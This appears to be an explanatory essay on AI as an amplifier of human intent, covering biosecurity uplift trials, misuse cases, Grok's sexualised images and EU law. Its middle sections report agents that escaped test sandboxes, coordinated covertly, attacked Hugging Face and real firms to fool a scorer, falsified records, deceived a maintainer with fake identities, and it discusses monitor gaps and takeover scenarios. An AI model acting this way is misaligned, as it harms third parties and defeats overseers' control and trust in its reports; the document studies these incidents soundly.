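Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Nine finishers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would finish with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the actual completion rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

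Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI having no effect. For a novice who would succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, that means 14 per cent with it, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. They put the probability that AI helped at about 86 per cent. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, which also suggests a modest benefit.

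Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations done for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models had also often given wrong advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, whereas people's practical skills have not improved. It would take another trial to find out whether accurate advice is enough. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other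 SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to stop people.

Anthropic's assessment of its own models has moved in the same direction. In September 2026, it wrote that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It said that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain", and it has restricted them more tightly. This doubt concerns experts more than novices. Hong and colleagues had also warned against treating their result as a worst case.

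Their trial also cannot show whether AI tempts more people to try, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants and supplied the laboratory. Nor does it show how much AI helps people who already have the skills. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, thinks this second danger is the more immediate one. She said that AI then amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. This is Toyama's multiplier again, and it is only partly reassuring, because although most people with bad intentions would stay incompetent, a state weapons programme would benefit a great deal.

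### Why intentions are hard to police

Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could support a weapons programme. They worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they or their suppliers had disguised where the scientists were. "We do not assert that they intended harm," the company wrote. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, went beyond what the company had claimed, while Fox Business included the word "possible" in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

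Anthropic was cautious because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the user may not know which it is for. It noted that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI system that perfectly understood each of those researchers would have found no wish to hurt anyone, but by helping them it would still have amplified the intentions of the people in charge.

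Users also turn to other models when Claude refuses. In the first case, a company resold access to several AI models, and its developer set up a system that sent a more permissive competitor the requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had said the problem was excessive refusals. In another case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, which probably gave the researcher less help. In the last two, the filters let most of the work through by design, since Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons and the researchers were studying new compounds. Anthropic banned those two users for breaking its rules on location, which is much easier to establish than intent.

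The same difficulty arises with ordinary crime. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, these invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like the role-play that many companion apps offer legally, and Claude nearly always stayed in character. The studio defrauded its customers by telling them that everyone on the apps was human, and that claim didn't appear in the conversations.

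A better filter would help less than one might expect, because hostile requests are rare. In an invented example with 100 hostile requests among ten million, a filter that caught 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest would stop 90 hostile requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.01 per cent, it would stop about eleven legitimate requests for each hostile one. To do much better, the filter would need information about who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

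Anthropic similarly concluded that no filter can allow the benefits and prevent the harms when intent is so hard to identify, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, warned that strict limits could obstruct useful research, because malicious and normal research use very similar methods (Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*). Checking the user instead of the request avoids some of that obstruction, but only for scientists who can prove their credentials.

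### Refusal and amplification

The GTG-1002 attackers had to invent a security firm only because Anthropic had trained Claude to apply standards other than its user's. A pure amplifier would have helped them without the lie. Every protection against misuse by the user relies to some extent on such standards. The alternative is a system that does whatever anyone asks, as Grok did when it made sexual images of people on request.

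A developer can add such standards by using a separate filter to block certain requests, which leaves the model itself as obedient as before, or by training the model to judge requests for itself. A model trained this way can handle cases that a list of banned requests would miss, but it can also fail in unexpected ways. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that two of its models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer.

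Giving a system judgement also makes it less like a tool. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* proposes that in dangerous areas of biology, an AI agent should be able to "recognize, resist, and report" a harmful path, even when its task is permissible. A smoke alarm recognises danger and is still a tool, but a system that reports its user to someone else is taking a side. It might catch a poisoner but might also report a student who phrased a question badly.

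The standards also burden honest users. GTG-1002's story about defensive testing was false, but thousands of real testers could truthfully tell Claude the same thing. Refusing them all would deprive companies of help in finding their own weaknesses, while believing everyone who tells that story would let attackers through. Access for trusted users avoids this dilemma by checking identities, but then an AI company decides who counts as a legitimate scientist or security tester. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, told reporters in a remark quoted by Common Dreams, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction." He has a point, and governments would have more right than companies to set these rules. But governments are not neutral either, since by Anthropic's account the 2025 attackers worked for one, and a state that vets its own scientists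 would presumably approve those in its own weapons programme.

Any kind of refusal also depends on someone controlling access to the system. David Heslop, a public health researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in the same Zaobao article that open-weight models, which people can download and run privately, are harder to restrict. Their users can also retrain them to refuse less. So anyone willing to use a model somewhat weaker than the best will likely be able to get one that amplifies their intent with few or no refusals.

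### Catastrophe without an AI that wants anything

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI could permanently disempower humanity if it combines great ability at tasks that bring power, the capacity to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what power would let it do. He is concerned with systems that seek power for themselves, but people can supply the planning and the understanding. A government or small group that wanted to seize power would need AI only for the ability, and the result could be as permanent for everyone else. If AI systems gain that ability before they develop dangerous goals, this kind of catastrophe could happen first.

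GTG-1002 is a small example of people setting the goal and making a few decisions while an AI does most of the work. Large crimes have usually required many accomplices, some of whom may refuse to help or report the crime. Replacing them with an AI system removes that obstacle unless the system can also refuse.

Human direction may make catastrophe less likely. A person can supervise only so many systems, people who coordinate leave traces, and the police have long experience of investigating people. Most people who want power also want a functioning world to have power over. These reasons are weaker when a group already controls the police or when someone wants mass death. As systems become more autonomous, each person can also supervise more of them, and the six minutes of review in the example above may fall to one.

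Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) goes further and argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. The title refers to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts to protect its mission. On this view, the real danger is AI "doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". The essay's examples are a stock market crash caused by trading programs, YouTube recommendations that promoted controversy because it held viewers' attention, and simulated drones that cut their communication links when the links interfered with a mission.

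These are poor examples of obedience. The first two are closer to mistaken instructions, in which people asked for profit or attention and forgot to ask for anything else. In the third, the drones departed from their commanders' intent, since no commander who saw the plan would have approved it. A system that understood what its users really wanted would have avoided most of this harm, so better obedience is part of the solution. The argument is much stronger for misuse, where a more faithful system does more harm, but the essay barely discusses misuse.

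Making AI less obedient carries its own risk, because a system that overrides people for good reasons might also do so for bad ones. People can still correct, retrain or switch off a system that only refuses, and a wrong refusal usually just delays them. They have to trust a system's judgement far more if it takes action against its user. Claude could have stopped GTG-1002 just by refusing, if it had known what it was doing.

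### The defenders' reply

In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data that the case produced. The argument matters for the idea of amplification because harm need not rise if AI strengthens attackers and defenders equally.

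Whether AI helps attackers and defenders equally is an empirical question. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, most security professionals thought until 2025 that AI was helping defence faster than attack, but that year brought a shift. In a worrying example from Anthropic's 2026 report, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if they could, change it until it passed. Defenders used to create extra work for attackers by learning to recognise their malware, but in this case the extra work shifted back to the defenders.

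Defenders have the advantage of being able to inspect their own code and fix weaknesses before anyone attacks, but they have to do it nearly everywhere. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance of at least one such flaw is 63 per cent. If AI helps the defenders cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per system, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, but if they overlook ten of the systems, it is 17 per cent. An attacker can adopt a new AI model in an afternoon, so the argument that defenders have advantages too is most convincing for organisations that can move nearly as quickly.

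It is weaker in biology, where nobody can send out a vaccine overnight like a software update. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to narrow the gap by speeding up medical research and keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article reports that RAND warns no single safeguard will be enough and recommends restricting access to AI, screening orders for weapon materials, detecting misuse and preparing a response. Screening orders and preparing a response would work even if the attacker's AI never refused a request.

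In computer security, defenders will need their own agents to keep up with attackers who use agents. The defenders' agents will have to know how to break into systems, and their owners' good intentions won't guarantee that they stay within bounds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to.

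## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity problems. In each problem, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". AI companies run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. OpenAI believed it had cut each agent off from the internet and from the other agents.

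The most detailed account of what followed comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Each agent's instructions were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. The agents therefore had permission to attack one program in one way. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact wording of the instructions.

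### What the agents did

ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the problems, nobody can get the flag by using the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these problems began looking for ways to cheat. Some came across traces of other agents and improvised a message board, and some escaped from their test environment onto the internet. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over three days they took control of servers, copied a limited amount of private data and collected passwords to other systems.

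The agents also broke into systems outside Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had already broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Few of the other 500 declined to join. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined, so most of the 500 were probably inactive at the time. Tens of thousands of other agents never found the board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

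A few agents did refuse. One wrote that taking over Hugging Face's machines was "clearly unethical" and would not take part. Another noted that its instructions didn't cover real systems and paused. Then a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent, which had looked for permission, treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no right to give it.

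### Who noticed, and what OpenAI changed

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert about odd activity on the company's own systems, and a day later they worked out that OpenAI was the attacker.

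People at OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI were able to stop the agents throughout, but that ability was no safeguard while they didn't know they needed to use it.

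OpenAI has since locked away the research model behind most of the attack, delayed training runs and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

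### What the agents were after

At first it looked as if the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. METR's inquiry changed that picture. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any problem. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. (The investigators write about what agents "believed" and "wanted", which is shorthand for what the agents' written reasoning contained.)

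OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack did not help the agents even by their own standard.

On one reading, the agents pursued the developers' measure of success too literally. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, even if the developers didn't want it. Researchers call the unwanted result reward hacking. In a well-known example, a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle and collect the same targets, and never finished the course. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the environment's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls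 this sort of conduct "genie behavior", which suggests the folk-tale genie who grants a wish exactly as worded.

The comparison needs some care because the wording of OpenAI's instructions ruled out what the agents did in pursuit of the score. Cheating may well have raised scores before, too. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 problems, but the designers' estimate implies that at least 269 have no legitimate solution. If both figures are right, models had already found the flag for about 70 impossible problems, presumably by methods that the instructions forbade and the scoring did not take into account.

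On the other reading, the agents had acquired an aim that nobody gave them, either to help the group or to gain access for its own sake. Some stopped reasoning about their own problem. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own test but would give the other agents useful information. This "peer altruism" was one of the things that surprised Cotra, who wrote about the investigation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

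The sacrifices are weaker evidence than they seem. The agents thought that any agent that had seen its flag by improper means was "poisoned", because the scorer would find this in its record and fail it. A poisoned agent therefore had nothing left to lose, as the agents recruiting for these experiments argued. They also warned newcomers not to look at their flags, which makes sense if everyone's score still mattered. But nobody had asked the agents to sacrifice themselves for other agents' scores. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught some agents to work in teams, and the habit of helping may have the same origin.

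The most likely explanation combines the two readings. The pursuit of a score explains where the agents started and what they looked for, and their habit of cooperating explains how a few stuck programs became 700 attackers. On either reading, the attack departed from what OpenAI intended, since nobody there who saw the plan beforehand would have recognised it as the test they had set.

### How to tell the readings apart

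Experiments could separate the two readings better than further argument. The table gives some possible tests and what each reading predicts.

| Change to the test | If agents pursue a passing score | If agents pursue access or the group's success |
|---|---|---|
| Show them that the flag they have will pass | They submit it and stop | They carry on |
| Give full marks for reporting an impossible problem | They report it | They report it, then carry on |
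| Ask for a sacrifice from agents likely to pass | They refuse | Many agree |
| Offer access that can't affect any score | They ignore it | They take it |

Outsiders can't run these tests on the model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI has deactivated it and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible security measure, but it leaves investigators with only the records. They might still be able to run the third test on those, by checking whether agents with a good chance of passing volunteered as readily as poisoned ones. The move against OpenAI's own network after 13 July might also be informative, though the agents could have been looking for the scorer there. OpenAI excluded that week from METR's inquiry.

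The records also have problems. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the material. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one investigator semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better organised or better intentioned than they were. They didn't catch it lying but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently all in small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer.

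Developers would need different fixes depending on which reading is right. If the agents were only trying to get a passing score, developers should remove impossible problems, reward honest failure and make the scorer harder to fool. If the agents had picked up an aim of their own, better scoring would not remove it, and they might behave well on the improved test but pursue the aim elsewhere. Developers would then need to keep agents apart, limit what they can reach and find out how training produced the aim. METR has called for this last kind of inquiry, into the "motives" behind such incidents and where they came from, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

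OpenAI's changes cover both possibilities, which is reasonable while nobody knows which is right. OpenAI also found that agents had cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, one involving a protein database and another a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies what AI agents can do and why, thought this suggested deeper causes, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. The cheating does make it hard to blame ExploitGym alone, but it doesn't favour either explanation, because a model that had learned in training to chase scores would also cheat on spreadsheets.

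Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents could soon keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. The July agents were some way from this, because the concealment METR found was aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. One reader of her essay suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description, and that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That is little comfort, because a system that tries hard enough to pass has a reason to seek control over whatever decides whether it passes, and in an AI company that includes people.

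### Anthropic's faulty instructions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Of the three organisations affected, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

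Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left internet access open. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. When a model found a real company's server, it had good reason to think the server was part of the exercise. Anthropic's staff would have thought the same, because they also believed the environment was sealed. Up to that point, the models were acting on mistaken instructions.

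The models then differed in what they did once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had first reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.
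- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

The research model's run is the clearest case of a mistaken instruction, and the model ended it on its own. The Opus runs also began with a mistaken instruction, but they became departures from intent once the model knew something that would have made its instructors call off the attack if they had known it too. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes it reasoning this way in only two of the four runs, which leaves the other two unexplained.

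Mythos 5 is harder to classify. If it sincerely believed the registry was part of a simulation, the instructions were to blame. But it had considered that the registry was real, then rejected this on weak evidence and reached the conclusion that let it continue. It also went to great lengths for a simulated exercise, including trying to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

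Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and settings around a model. That seems right about how the incidents started, but less so about why four of the six runs continued. The company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautioned that three incidents are not an experiment.

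### The British runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But one agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the rate may not hold elsewhere.

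In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American, AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

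The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that solving the challenge required going beyond its intended scope. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the tests. Its general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

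AISI remains unsure when the agent understood it was acting on the real world. But its report mentions no false assurance that internet access was blocked, and Mythos 5 still behaved much as it had in Anthropic's test. So the false statement in Anthropic's instructions probably doesn't fully explain the model's behavior in that test.

### How much the test conditions explain

Bad test design seems to explain at least part of this. The developers and AISI told systems to hack, removed the safeguards that customers' versions have, set some problems that nobody could solve and then failed to monitor the tests. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Several of the remedies are simple. For example, Anthropic thinks its models would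 probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope.

This account explains how the incidents became possible, and it should reassure people who use these models for everyday work, but it doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's agents did have a clear limit on their method, and they spent days trying to get round it. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The test conditions alone also can't explain why systems in similar conditions behaved differently. A few of OpenAI's agents left the message board while most joined in, and one of Anthropic's models stopped where another carried on.

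People also often set tasks up wrongly. The shop owner who forgets about the tax office makes the same kind of error as Anthropic and Irregular, but has fewer engineers to catch it. Much of a system's safety therefore depends on what it does when its instructions are impossible or based on a false belief. A tool that only displays an answer will usually do little harm in that situation, but an agent can keep looking for another way to finish the job, which is much of what customers pay for.

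OpenAI itself seems to doubt that better tests are enough. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Flawed test conditions could explain why it used the pause partly to secure its research systems, and the abilities of its Astra model, then unreleased, gave it a separate reason for caution. But OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run, which it would hardly need if the only fault lay in how it had run its tests.

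## The Grok image scandal and the law on who is responsible

Six months before OpenAI's agents did harm by going far beyond their instructions, the chatbot Grok caused a scandal by doing what users asked. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has its own account on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X gave users a quick way to have Grok edit any picture on the network, whether or not the person who posted it agreed. Many used it to put women in bikinis or see-through clothes, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok's account published the results as replies, often directly under the original photograph.

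### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classed about 65 per cent of them as sexualised. That implies about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. Around 100 of the sexualised images in the sample seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

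Chance has little effect on the first figure because the sample was large. The figure for children is less precise, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, and it didn't look at what users had asked for. Its three million images may therefore include some of invented people and some that users made by editing photos of themselves.

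Other counts used narrower definitions or other samples. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from 25 December. He found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classified about 2 per cent as showing people who looked 18 or younger, but neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

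Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) later said that Grok had helped generate millions of non-consensual, sexually explicit images. None of these counts establishes that, because they include bikini images, which aren't explicit, and nobody measured consent. Even if only one in ten of the three million images showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 images.

### The comparison with a pen

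X first blamed its users. An account that often promotes Musk wrote that criticising Grok was like blaming a pen for writing something bad, because the person holding the pen decides what to write. Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X then made Musk's position official in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

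The comparison to a pen is right that the user set the goal, which makes this misuse in the terms used so far. Somebody typed every request, and a man who asks for a picture of his colleague without her clothes knows what he is doing. But a person with a pen has to do nearly all the work. Few people can draw a convincing nude of a stranger, and editing a photograph by hand takes skill and time. Grok made the picture in seconds, required no skill from the user, and then published it under its own name.

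xAI and X also made choices that no pen maker makes. They decided to put the editing feature on other people's photographs, to let Grok reply in public and to leave its refusals weak. A closer comparison would be a shop that alters whatever photograph a customer brings in and pins the result up in its window. The customer is still to blame for the request, but nobody would say that the shop had only sold him a pen.

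The companies could also have foreseen the abuse, because it had already happened. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that X users were getting Grok to remove women's clothes in pictures. That August, xAI released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned the same month that xAI's image generator was close to being a nudification tool. When the bikini pictures spread in January, Musk responded to some of them with laughing emojis.

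Much of the harm was also preventable. After X announced restrictions, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves or one another, often stating that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests. When the reporters gave the same or similar requests to OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems, all of them refused. These refusals show that a company can build an image tool that turns down obvious requests of this kind, though a few dozen prompts can't show that those systems never fail.

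The pen comparison rests on the older idea that technology is neutral and only people's uses of it are good or bad. The historian Melvin Kranzberg rejected this idea in 1986, writing that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral". A pen comes close to neutral because its design hardly favours one sentence over another. The developer of an image generator has to decide which requests it will refuse, even if the decision is to refuse none, so the generator can't be neutral in the same way. Toyama's example of a gun, which magnifies an intent to hurt, fits Grok better than the pen does.

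### What X changed and what regulators did

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for any user, and that it would block such images more widely in countries where they were illegal. These measures undercut the company's first position, because a pen maker can't control who uses its pens or what they draw.

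Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties X may have breached, which mostly concern what the company did before and after the harm. X had to assess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change to its service, take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

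The British law had a gap in how it covered AI tools, because Parliament wrote it mainly for services on which people share things with one another. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the making of illegal images in xAI's separate Grok app, where a user can create a picture without posting it. So Ofcom could act against X for publishing a picture but not against xAI, whose tool made it, even though Musk controlled both companies. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation into X.

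Other governments acted faster or more widely. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission opened its own investigation later in January.

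### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the wording of the ban, which sets different conditions for suppliers and users.

| Who | When the ban applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a dedicated app | Making such images is the system's purpose | An app that advertises undressing classmates |
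| Supplier of a general system | Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without much technical work, and the safeguards are inadequate | A chatbot that edits any photo and refuses nothing |
| Business or other professional user | It uses a system in order to make such images | A gossip site that fakes a nude of a singer |
| Private person | The Act doesn't apply, though criminal law may | A man who does the same to a neighbour at home |

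The general-system rule is nearly a direct answer to the pen comparison. It covers design, foreseeable misuse and prevention, so a company can break it without wanting anyone to make such images. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. A company will therefore find it hard to argue that its system could not have refused a request that rival systems refuse. The company must also correct misuse that people report.

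European officials have described the ban in conflicting ways. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind it, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Her description fits three of the four rows, but the rule on general systems depends on how the supplier built the product. The regulation lets companies develop the ability to make such images but forbids them to sell it without protection, so neither description is quite accurate.

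The ban also misses much of what happened in January. For adults, it covers realistic images of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and expressly leaves out partial nudity that shows neither. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* lists a fake picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini among the images that led to the outrage. The ban probably wouldn't cover an ordinary bikini picture. A narrow rule is easier to defend as a limit on free expression, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a faked bikini picture may still be hurt by it.

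Enforcement has started unevenly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the EU's ten most popular nudification sites still accessible on the first day, UA.News reports, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed regulators. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher amount and small ones the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small firm that earns €1 million a year from nudification therefore risks at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. The ban will probably change the behaviour of companies like xAI more than that of nudification apps.

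### When a company says the software did it

X called its system a tool, while other companies have described their software as responsible for itself. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page on the website showed, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

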